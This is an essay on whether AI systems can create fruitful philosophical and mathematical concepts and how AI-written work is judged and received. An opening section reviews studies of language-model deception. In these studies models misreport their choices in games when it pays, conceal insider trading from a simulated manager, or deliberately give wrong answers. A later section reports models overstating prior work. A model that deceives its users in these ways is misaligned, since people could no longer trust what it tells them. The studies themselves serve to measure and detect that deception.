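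Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the clearly deceptive or clearly honest examples they need to test such a detector. Like Ward and colleagues, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda connect belief with behaviour, but they use Dennett's test of whether attributing a belief helps to predict what the system does.

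Predictions of this kind involve beliefs, goals and actions together, and one usually needs to know two of these to work out the third. People watching an animal can often guess that it wants food or safety, and so infer what it believes. In the game with S and T, the rules specify each player's points for each result. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit what it does. In a plain conversation, they also have no separate actions to compare with its words.

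Smith and colleagues give several examples of how labels can go wrong:

- A widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, while describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. The test would label this dishonest, but the model may have thought it was writing fiction.
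- Researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It then insisted that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of this, so the instruction may have changed what it believed.
- A user told Gemma 3 that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a weapon. The model often gave a wrong answer, then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone trying to deceive the user would hardly have said so.

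Another problem is that deception can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a reflex. They recommend similar experiments for AI systems, in which researchers vary the situation and see how the model's behaviour changes.

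### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), Yakov Shkolnikov tries to set out what such experiments would need to establish. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses two coins to complete the sentences "I will/will not trade on insider information" and "I will/will not admit this to the user". A quarter of the time, it announces that it will make the trade and conceal it from the user. Researchers who looked only at the output would call this deceptive, but nothing in the machine chose concealment because of its effect on anyone.

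Language models also choose words partly at random, so the same thing can happen with them. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a factual record and measured whether they favoured a true or a false answer about it. In cases where the random choice could produce the false answer, about one answer in five was false. The model had rated some of these false answers as less likely than the true one.

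The disagreement over definitions is partly about purpose, as it was with the moth. Shkolnikov thinks a broad definition such as Park and colleagues' can be useful for classifying risks, because a false belief can do the same damage whatever produced it, but is too coarse to explain why a model misled someone. For that purpose, he defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, intending both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. His definition brings back intention, which other researchers had dropped to make experiments easier.

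Shkolnikov also doubts some attempts to measure belief. In one study of deception on harmless prompts, researchers asked a model a hard question and later an easier one, and took the second answer as what it had really believed. He objects that the second answer shows only what the model favours after reading the easier question.

### How the dispute over intention has changed

Formal definitions have not settled whether deception requires intention. AI researchers have mostly written their own definitions, and of the studies discussed here, only the one Ward coauthored computes whether a system meets his conditions. That study used two small games in which the researchers knew everyone's payoffs.

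But some experiments now come close to his test for intention, even when the researchers avoid the word. Taylor and Bergen had 18 language models play simple games in which the model chose an option and told the other player what it had chosen before that player chose. In one variation, the other player had already chosen, so a false message could not affect that player's choice. In another, nobody could win points. If models gave false messages only by mistake, these changes should make little difference. In general, the models misreported their choices more often when doing so could help them.

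Shkolnikov had models play a trader who had used inside information and was reporting to a manager. He varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. If she didn't know, concealing the tip could mislead her. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in that case than when she already knew, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

Both experiments replace the question of whether a model has intentions with the question of whether it would still mislead someone if doing so had no effect. Ward and colleagues deserve some credit for stating that question precisely, but people who study animals had long asked much the same thing. The new question also doesn't always have a single answer. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the effect of the manager's knowledge on Gemma was 59 points when Shkolnikov phrased the question about the tip positively and 8 points when he phrased it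 negatively.

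## Judging fruitfulness before decades of use

Carnap valued an exact concept mostly for its fruitfulness, but people can usually recognize fruitfulness only after others have spent years building on the concept. If an AI system could propose a hundred definitions of agency in a day, waiting that long to judge them would be far too slow. Researchers would need some way to guess which definitions were worth years of work.

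### Ramsey's theory of degrees of belief

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability", which shows how to measure how strongly someone believes something. Suppose again that someone's utilities are 1 for a week in the mountains, 0.7 for the beach and 0 for staying at home. They are offered a deal that sends them to the mountains if the trains are running and leaves them at home if not. If they like this deal exactly as much as a guaranteed week at the beach, their degree of belief that the trains are running is 0.7. In general, if someone likes an outcome with utility *b* exactly as much as a deal that gives them utility *a* if a claim is true and *c* if it is false, their degree of belief in the claim is (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*).

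Ramsey also explained how to measure the utilities without assuming that anyone knows any chances. He then argued that consistent degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and that anyone who broke those laws could be made to lose money by a clever bettor, whatever happened.

Ramsey died in January 1930, aged 26, and the essay came out in 1931. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), it was not very widely discussed until after 1954, when the statistician Leonard Savage published a similar theory. Zappia's *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (2026) describes the reactions before then. John Maynard Keynes, whose own theory of probability Ramsey had attacked, called Ramsey's work on the subject "fragmentary and not completely satisfactory". Bertrand Russell found the essay "less penetrating than his work on mathematical logic". Harold Jeffreys, another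 leading theorist of probability, treated Ramsey as a mere follower of Thomas Bayes.

Economists became interested in Ramsey's ideas only after von Neumann and Morgenstern revived expected utility in the 1940s. Their theorem covered gambles with known chances, and economists wanted to extend it to decisions where nobody knows the chances. Ramsey had already done this, but Savage started from the work of Bruno de Finetti, who had reached similar ideas independently. Savage recognized Ramsey's importance only later. The theory would probably have spread even if nobody had rediscovered Ramsey's essay, so neglect of a text does not always delay the use of its ideas.

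Another of Ramsey's ideas took even longer to prove useful. In a footnote written in 1929, he suggested that people arguing about "If p, will q?" suppose that p is true and then work out how strongly to believe q. From the 1960s, Ernest Adams and Robert Stalnaker developed this idea into two influential theories of conditional sentences. Someone judging Ramsey's work in 1931 by its value to probability theory would have missed this use.

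### Why some definitions prove fruitful

In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, Tappenden asks what makes a mathematical definition good. He answers that fruitful definitions have significant consequences, and that a consequence is often significant because it helps explain why something is true. His main example comes from quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders.

Given two different odd primes, such as 3 and 7, one can ask whether any square number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and whether any leaves the same remainder as 7 when divided by 3. The answers are always the same, though the questions seem unrelated, unless both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Then the answers always differ. Both 3 and 7 leave that remainder, and the answer is no to the first question and yes to the second.

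The Legendre symbol (n/p) makes this easier to state. It is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p, −1 if none does, and 0 if p divides n. The theorem then becomes a single equation:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7, the left side is −1 × 1 and the right side is (−1)³, so both are −1. The symbol also shortens proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof had eight cases, which Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet reduced to two by using a slightly more general symbol.

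This could be a trick, since the definition just moves the separate cases out of the theorem and into the symbol. One could also "unify" the study of milkshakes and Saturn by defining a word that means "milkshake or Saturn". Tappenden argues that nobody can tell from the form of a definition whether it is a trick. The evidence that the Legendre symbol is more than one comes from later mathematics. Over nearly 200 years, mathematicians generalized quadratic reciprocity until they reached a theorem of Emil Artin's, which uses a function now called the Artin symbol. In the case of quadratic reciprocity, the Artin symbol is the Legendre symbol.

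Some of the evidence was available much sooner. For example, (mn/p) always equals (m/p) times (n/p). Tappenden calls properties like this "experience-tested indicators" that a function is well behaved, and a mathematician could check several of them in an afternoon. They are the closest thing in his account to an advance test of fruitfulness, but mathematicians trust them because of long experience with other functions. MacDermott and colleagues proved a similar property for their measure of goal-directedness, which doesn't depend on the unit of utility. Nobody has enough experience with successful definitions of agency to know how well such a property predicts fruitfulness.

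Another way to get early evidence of a definition's fruitfulness is to try it in a new setting. Schoolchildren learn that a prime is a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. For positive whole numbers, an equivalent definition is that a prime is a number above 1 that divides a product only if it divides at least one of the factors. The two definitions are no longer equivalent for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Here 2 satisfies the first definition but not the second, because it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor. Number theorists chose the second definition because the most important facts about primes depend on it. An AI system could quickly try a definition in many new settings, but someone would still have to decide which facts were important.

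### Whether a concept helps other reasoners

A more direct test is to give a new idea to someone else and see whether they can solve problems they couldn't solve before. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) tried this in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, using theorems that an AI system had found on its own.

Their system started with three axioms of elementary logic and one rule, which derives Y from X and "if X then Y". It had no human proofs or problems to learn from. At first it combined axioms at random. Whenever it reached a theorem, it trained itself to repeat the steps that had led there, and it used the theorem as a goal for later attempts. After each of six rounds, it chose which theorems to keep, discarding special cases of others and favouring those it had found once but could not reliably prove again. It could then use each chosen theorem as a single step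 in later proofs.

The system found tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38. It proved 30% of 30 problems based on a logic textbook, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort proved about 23%. GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5 proved more of the problems when Ota and colleagues gave them the 38 theorems.

Two of the theorems helped GPT-5 prove that if A is true, then anything follows from not-A. One was nearly the same statement, with A and not-A in the opposite order. The other was

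(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))).

This is one of the original axioms with an irrelevant condition, D, added in the middle. A person asked to pick out promising theorems would probably have rejected it.

This is good evidence that usefulness can be measured without asking anyone's opinion. It is weaker evidence that the system's rule for choosing theorems was good, because the comparison was with having no extra theorems, and a different 38 theorems might have helped as much. Each model also tried each problem only once.

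The system found theorems rather than definitions, but researchers could adapt the test. They could give a definition of deception to one group of people or AI systems and not to another, then ask both groups to predict when a chatbot will mislead its users. If the first group did better, the definition would have some predictive value, but it might still not be faithful. A definition that counted honest mistakes as deception could do well on this test, because honest mistakes also mislead users.

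### Compression and societies of AI mathematicians

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) lists ten criteria for an AI system that makes mathematical discoveries on its own. The system should propose new definitions as well as theorems, pick out a few of its proposals as especially interesting, and give reasons for its choices. There should also be independent evidence that it chose well, and it should keep making discoveries as it adds earlier ones to its knowledge.

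A definition may be worth choosing because it shortens existing mathematics. Suppose a phrase of 20 symbols occurs 50 times in a collection of proofs. Replacing it with one new symbol reduces those 1,000 symbols to 50, and stating the definition takes about 20, so the net saving is about 930. The savings can become enormous when definitions build on one another. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a finding that the longest proof in Mathlib has about 600 lines, but would grow to about 10¹⁰⁴ if written out in Lean's basic terms.

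Compression is easy to calculate, but a concept scores well on it by summarizing what people have already written. In 1931 Ramsey's theory would have shortened very little, because hardly anyone was writing proofs about degrees of belief. A bad concept can also score well, since a word for "lie or honest mistake" might shorten many sentences about people who were misled. Tappenden argues elsewhere that one can't measure how well a theory unifies its subject by counting axioms or patterns of argument, because it also matters whether the theory's concepts are natural or artificial.

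Barkeshli and colleagues also imagine a society of AI mathematicians that set their own problems, prove theorems, and record and rank useful concepts. They don't yet have a way to score such a society's progress. They think the ultimate test is whether its discoveries help or interest people, and they suggest tracking how often people later use its concepts. Later use would be good evidence, but waiting for it brings back the delay that early tests are meant to avoid.

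### Forecasts and tests on past concepts

Experts could instead forecast how widely people will use a concept. The historical evidence on how well this would work is mixed. Gauss saw early on that looking for new proofs of quadratic reciprocity would be rewarding, and mathematicians' work over the next two centuries proved him right. Keynes and Russell knew as much about probability and logic as almost anyone, yet neither saw the importance of Ramsey's essay. These are famous cases, so they don't show how often experts are right about ordinary ones.

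Researchers could test how well a judge predicts fruitfulness by showing it old concepts and hiding what happened later. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with those that people went on to make. Such a model could also be used as a judge. Talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931, has training data that ends just before Ramsey's essay was published. Researchers could show it the essay alongside other work on probability from the same period and ask which ideas people would build on, though talkie may not be capable enough to give a useful answer.

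The test would have to include many concepts that proved unfruitful, since otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by approving everything. Suppose 5 concepts in 100 prove fruitful, and a judge approves 80% of those and only 10% of the rest. It would approve 4 fruitful concepts and between 9 and 10 others, so about 70% of its approvals would be wrong.

A modern model's memory could spoil such a test. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) examined research ideas from 2022 and 2023 that reviewers had graded for novelty. Current models appeared to recognize 72% of the ideas with the highest grade, compared with 33% of those with the lowest. A model could therefore seem to have good judgment when it was remembering which papers became known.

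### How well AI systems judge new work

The mathematicians who run First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, consider finding the right definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems. However, they have no concrete proposals for an experiment that would measure it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They had about 30 experts grade proofs by four AI systems, and at least one system gave an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. The experts could grade the proofs in a few days because they could check whether each one worked or could be repaired, but they had no similar standard for judging whether a definition would be useful.

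Whether an idea is new should be easier to judge than whether it will be fruitful, since the evidence already exists. AI systems can often make this judgment, but they don't always communicate it. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers that a conference had just accepted, and asked six leading models whether anyone had already studied them. The models could search earlier papers but not the ones that answered the questions. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% of the questions as unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but said so clearly for only 8% in ordinary answers. In those answers, it usually acknowledged that the question was open but described most of the necessary work as already done. For the other five models, the gap between yes-or-no and ordinary answers was 30 to 62 percentage points.

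The models also exaggerated what earlier papers had done. Of their 43 claims that a paper had answered all of one of these questions, or all but one part, 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed more from their judgments.

A new framework is usually closely related to others, so this habit could easily make it sound less original than it is. Jeffreys did something similar when he treated Ramsey as a follower of Bayes. Zyskind's simple remedy was to build the answer from the model's separate judgment and its checks of each paper, which raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

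Asking models to grade a question's novelty worked less well than asking them for the probability that someone had studied it. Zyskind paired questions that had been studied with similar ones that hadn't. Given one question of each kind, the models' grades, on a scale from 1 to 5, would identify the unstudied one about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Their probability estimates would identify it 84% of the time. So it seems better to ask AI systems specific questions with definite answers than to ask for an overall impression.

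In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found related weaknesses. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better work by people. A system with both faults would be a poor judge of which of its own definitions mattered most.

### Letting each generation of AI judge the next

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to train better judges, called the escalating ladder:

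1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions.
2. Developers use these grades to train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The plan depends on people and AI systems being able to recognize philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, did very good philosophy than to do it as well as he did. The same is true of many other skills; for example, most people who enjoy a good novel could not write one.

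But in philosophy, judging may be no easier than producing. If someone makes a persuasive but false claim about an algorithm, others can run the algorithm and check. If an AI system wrote a long, eloquent case for its theory of value that nobody could refute, readers might still be unable to tell whether the theory was right. If AI systems learned to be persuasive instead of correct, the ladder would still seem to work at every step. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case better reasoning would not lead to agreement.

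The ladder is more promising for judging arguments than for judging fruitfulness. People often agree about whether an objection works, as Cooper and colleagues found, so the first step can start from reliable judgments. Keynes and Russell could recognize good philosophy, but that didn't enable them to foresee what economists would need twenty years later. Each generation may also pass its blind spots to the next, since AI judges tend to favour systems that resemble them. Testing every generation on old concepts, with the later evidence hidden, would catch some of these errors.

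### Decades of use in a few weeks

If nobody can predict a framework's fruitfulness, AI systems might be able to reveal it sooner. Thousands of them could spend a few weeks applying a new definition of agency, proving theorems with it and revising it. Bentham's Bulldog notes that philosophy needs few physical experiments, so AI systems may be able to make progress in it quickly.

A result would clearly count if the definition helped the systems solve a problem that people had already posed, even if no person had done the work. The lack of human involvement would matter more if the systems only used the definition to answer questions they had made up themselves. Barkeshli and colleagues expect different reasoners to find different concepts useful. They suggest, for example, that a two-page explanation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might satisfy a superhuman mathematician but would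 leave most people lost. A concept could therefore be fruitful for AI systems but of little use to us.

There is some reason to expect that the concepts useful to AI systems will overlap with those useful to people. AI systems also need concepts that shorten long arguments, because even a system a billion times faster than a person could not read a proof with 10¹⁰⁴ lines. The theorems that Ota and colleagues' small program found useful also helped GPT-5, which works very differently. But both were solving the same kind of logic problem, and people use a concept such as deception for much more than proofs, including deciding whom to trust and whom to blame.

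A simulated history would also leave out problems that come from the world. Economists took up Ramsey's theory to understand decisions under uncertainty, and Halpern and Moses found a flaw in the standard definition of common knowledge because real messages take time to arrive. AI systems could simulate a computer network well enough to find that flaw, but they would have more trouble anticipating how people in a courtroom or workplace would respond to a new definition of deception.

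In one respect, though, compressed use could be better evidence than real history. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without Ramsey's theory to see what difference it made, but researchers could have many separate groups of AI systems work on the same list of human problems and give the new definition to a randomly chosen half. If the groups with the definition solved more of the problems, the difference would be due to the definition, and people would have a good reason to learn to use it.

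## How AI-written philosophy and mathematics have been received

There is no well-known case of people adopting an AI system's formal framework for a philosophical concept. The closest evidence of how they would react comes from philosophy papers that language models largely wrote and mathematical proofs that AI systems found. Mathematicians accepted an AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Philosophers still disagree about whether journals should consider AI-written papers.

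### An article by Claude in a philosophy journal

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. The journal named only Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, as the author, and the acknowledgments mention Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the philosophy news blog Daily Nous, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's writing, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest.

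Goldstein said he wanted to discover important new truths, and that using AI well helps people discover more of them. Jason Brennan, the journal's editor in chief, described the publication as an experiment. In *Philosophically speaking*, Linacre (2026) quotes the editor as saying that it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure, and that readers' arguments might inform the journal's policy.

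Goldstein's post drew a lot of discussion from readers, and the journal's decision was public eleven days later. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the journal will not accept AI-authored work again. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. Although people can share knowledge in many other ways, they have few other ways to show their talent.

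This reason has nothing to do with the quality of Claude's article and would apply equally to a brilliant definition of deception. If a journal rejects an AI system's framework under such a rule, the rejection is no evidence that the framework is poor. The case is also weak evidence about whether AI can originate concepts, because the thesis was Goldstein's.

Other journals give different reasons for their rules:

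- *Ethics* does not allow AI systems to be authors, because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. As Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports, authors must disclose any AI-generated content and how they produced it.
- Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations of their papers. The editors may retract a published article if they find out otherwise.
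- BJPS (2026), the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, expects to change its policy as AI and opinions about it change, but would rather be too strict than too permissive for now. Its editors regard philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not merely at producing truths.

A person could address the concern about responsibility by vouching for a machine's definition, but that would not so easily address Lazar's concern, because readers would still not know how much of the work showed the person's own ability.

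These rules are also hard to enforce. Maximilian Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht, estimates in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detection software and the rate of false alarms accepted. Authors have little incentive to disclose AI use. One commenter on Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed it. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) proposes a separate venue for philosophers who want to work openly with AI.

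Detection of AI-written text is improving. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg 2026) describes research showing that leading models can determine from a single text whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 could identify the author of 56% of private peer reviews. But BJPS forbids referees and editors to give submissions to any AI system, including the AI detector Pangram, because this would breach the authors' confidentiality. And no detector would catch someone who took a definition from an AI system and explained it in their own words. An AI system's definition could therefore be accepted without anyone but the supposed author knowing where it came from.

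### Authorship as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks journals should reject AI-written papers because readers have less evidence of their quality. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* sets out his argument. Readers have limited time and expertise, so they need some evidence that a paper is worth studying before they study it. An expert's authorship is better evidence of this than a language model's, and Schwitzgebel says this would be true even if the two texts were identical.

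Identical arguments are equally good, but Schwitzgebel is writing about readers who do not yet know how good an argument is. Suppose two people receive the same ten-page definition of agency, one from a respected colleague and the other from a chatbot. The first person has more reason to spend a week on it. If both read it and understand it completely, that difference disappears.

Schwitzgebel does not think that a human expert can close the gap by approving what a model wrote, because it is easy to accept approximate wording that the expert would not have chosen. When experts write for themselves, their word choices also reflect distinctions they may not be aware of. These choices matter a great deal in a formal definition. Whether deceivers must intend to affect someone's *belief* or only their *decision* is a one-word difference, but it determines whether letting in cold air to empty a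 room counts as deception. Someone who was only checking a draft could easily miss the difference, although Ward and colleagues wrote their own definition and still chose the version that counts this as deception.

In the comments on the post, Dale Miller accepts the argument when it is applied to unpublished papers but doubts that it justifies a ban by journals. Miller's reason is that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. Another commenter replies that even the best journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that authors have usually thought about their topic far more than referees have. This reply seems especially strong for a new framework, because referees can check its proofs and think of counterexamples but can't know after a few weeks whether it will be fruitful. They may therefore have to rely more than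 usual on the judgment of whoever proposed it.

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words but worries about requiring human authorship. Editors have no public way to verify that a human wrote a paper, so they would have to trust authors' promises or their own sense of what sounds human. Either would favour people the editors already trust, which anonymous review is supposed to prevent.

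A third objection comes from Matthew Braham, who asks whether an AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be worth reading. Such a proof now exists, and it is worth reading. But mathematicians didn't need to trust its author, since they had a proof checker and already cared about the statement being proved. Readers of a new definition of agency have no proof checker and no statement they already care about, so evidence about the author is more useful to them.

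Another commenter, who lacked that evidence, had Claude continue some half-written papers and sometimes could not follow its reasoning. The commenter would have assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and kept trying to understand it, but did not have the same confidence in Claude. New frameworks are usually hard to follow at first, so readers who give up early on AI-written work would miss some good ones.

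### Publishing AI work with a human sponsor

*Publishing Robots*, a draft by Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, argues that journals should publish excellent philosophy written by AI. It assumes that AI systems will be able to write excellent, original philosophy. In their view, journals exist mainly to spread such work, so editors should judge a paper by its quality and not by its author. They imagine that Bob wakes up to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a letter explaining what happened, and the editors accept the paper before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish it.

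They consider the worry that Bob might then get a job ahead of a better philosopher. They say this is a problem for hiring committees, because editors don't normally consider what a paper will do for someone's career. If an undergraduate's term paper is good enough for a top journal, the editors should publish it whether or not it will make her famous.

Under their *Sponsorship Model*, at least one person must vouch for each AI-written paper:

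1. The sponsors have an AI system write a paper on a problem they know well.
2. They review the manuscript and check its citations as carefully as they would their own.
3. If they think it is excellent, they submit it openly as an AI paper.
4. The journal reviews it in the usual way.

Eva and colleagues also want to limit how many such papers journals receive. They suggest, for example, letting each philosopher sponsor only one a year, requiring three sponsors for each paper, or barring sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year. They want people to stay involved partly because they fear AI systems could otherwise develop a kind of philosophy that people don't care about. They expect AI to be particularly useful in formal areas such as decision theory and confirmation theory, and think developers could train it to introduce new concepts.

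The sleepwriting example is persuasive partly because sleepwriting is rare. One such paper would not stop anyone from using publications to judge who is a good philosopher. If a third of all papers came about this way, publications would be a much worse guide, and Lazar's concern would be serious. Eva and colleagues can still say that judging philosophers is not what journals are for. Whether editors should accept that reply depends on how easily universities could find another way to identify good researchers.

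Dan Kaufman (2026) argues in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that the origin of an idea matters. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about free will, morality and knowledge for millennia and will never accumulate a "pile of truths". He compares philosophy to literature, in which a work's value depends on the author's voice and history. He also thinks that talking with other philosophers is essential to philosophy, and that people who write alone with a chatbot are giving this up.

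Several people replied on the blog where this appeared:

- One thinks that the long disagreements are a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms and what motion is. People made so much progress on these questions that they stopped counting them as philosophy.
- Another points out that people working in logic and parts of metaphysics do prove things, though they still have to interpret what the proofs mean for philosophy.
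- A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggests that philosophers accumulate results even if they don't accumulate truths. They know which arguments fail and which objections each theory faces, and AI systems could be very good at searching for more of these.

The first two replies fit formal frameworks well. Economists and computer scientists now do much of the work on common knowledge, and nobody who uses Aumann's theorem cares much about his voice. Kaufman's view is more plausible for concepts like beauty and obligation, where he thinks a system without feelings has little to contribute. Deception lies in between, because people want both to predict it and to say what is wrong with it.

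### Judging without knowing the author

Philosophers may also judge AI work differently when they know an AI produced it. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reports interviews with philosophers who found the models of the time too servile, passive and incurious, and who got more help from colleagues and books. Such interviews can't separate the quality of the models' work from what people expect of a machine.

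*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars and students that included a blind test. The participants proposed questions that they thought would best distinguish people from AI. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one randomly chosen question, and a language model answered every question. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

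| Year | Model | Average score for the model | Average score for the philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model scored higher than the philosophers on all six qualities the participants had chosen to rate, including originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet in interviews the same participants increasingly denied that AI could do genuine philosophy. One said that its answers "always operate within a given framework" and never question that framework.

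The ratings are weak evidence about philosophical ability. The study was small, some participants were undergraduates, and a specialist in logic might have had to answer a question about aesthetics. The model's lead was smallest in originality, and a short answer can be original without containing a new concept. But the contrast between the ratings and the interviews suggests that people's stated views about AI philosophy poorly predict how they would judge a particular piece.

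Two contests may soon provide better evidence. One is the AI Philosophy Competition, whose judges know that AI systems wrote most of each essay. Its organizers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, accepted up to three essays from each entrant until the end of October 2026, and results are due in January 2027. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative ways of producing the essays. Entrants chose their own topics, so the essays may not include a new formal framework.

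By contrast, the judges of a new prize in the philosophy of mind won't know which entries involved AI. Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, reports that entrants may use AI but must remove anything that would reveal whether they did. However well AI-assisted essays do, the result can't be attributed to judges favoring or penalizing them for using AI. A more direct test would be to show philosophers the same definition of agency and tell a randomly chosen half that an AI system wrote it. Any difference in ratings between the two groups would measure the effect of attributing the definition to AI.

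### How mathematicians received AI proofs

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician not involved in the work, confirmed the result with his own computer checks. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

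Mistakes can be found just as fast. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Once someone has found a wrong sign in a proof, there is little left to argue about, whereas philosophers were still arguing in this century about whether Lewis and Aumann had defined the same concept.

However, accepting that a proof is correct is only part of recognizing it. A group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion" of the process by which people would come to understand the results. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that the group also asked OpenAI to publish its prompts and the model's reasoning. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz thought the papers were so badly written that nobody could read them without help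 from AI, but she expected mathematicians to learn a lot from them.

Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who works on decision theory, raises a related concern in the comments on Schwitzgebel's argument. He has heard that AI systems are worse than people at producing reusable ideas while they prove things. If so, they could use up the conjectures mathematicians have to work on while adding few new concepts. Easwaran isn't sure this is true, or will stay true for long.

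The quick acceptance of AI proofs therefore doesn't show that mathematicians would quickly accept an AI system's definitions. Mathematicians had wanted to know since 1859 whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and the answer was valuable regardless of its source. Usually nobody wants a new definition when it first appears, so people have to be persuaded to learn it.

Some philosophical questions resemble mathematical conjectures. Weinberg's examples are whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies, and whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment. He expects AI to become good at answering them. Once people had accepted a formal definition of deception, many questions about deception would be of this kind, and people could accept an AI system's answers as readily as mathematicians accept its proofs.

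### What helped earlier frameworks

The human-written frameworks had several advantages that did not depend on the quality of the work. Nobody has measured how much each one mattered, but one can ask which of them an AI system's framework would share.

Authors usually defend and revise their work, as Oppenheimer and Zalta did with their version of Anselm's argument. An AI system can reply to objections much faster than any person, but it may defend a definition in one conversation and abandon it in the next. It also needs to recognize and reject bad objections, and the models in the Counterexample Game often responded to these by making their definitions longer. A human sponsor could take over the author's role, but would have to understand the framework about as well as an author would.

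Conferences could help people find out whether a sponsor understands a machine's definition. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, announces an annual conference and volume on the philosophy of AI and computing, with Lazar as executive editor. Lazar thinks the conference is especially important now that AI systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper". A sponsor who had merely approved a definition would probably struggle to answer an hour of questions about it.

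A theory can also succeed without its author, as Ramsey's did after his death, when Savage developed a similar one and other people found uses for it. An AI system's framework might likewise succeed only after a person adopts or reinvents it.

Ideas also spread through teaching and collaboration. An AI system could write a textbook on its own framework in an afternoon and tutor anyone who asked. But students who spend years on a framework have a reason to develop it and teach it to others, and a chatbot can't support or recommend them in the same way a supervisor can. A sponsor with students or a research group could provide that support. Everitt helped write three definitions of agency with different colleagues, and such collaboration is one way an approach survives the problems of its early versions.

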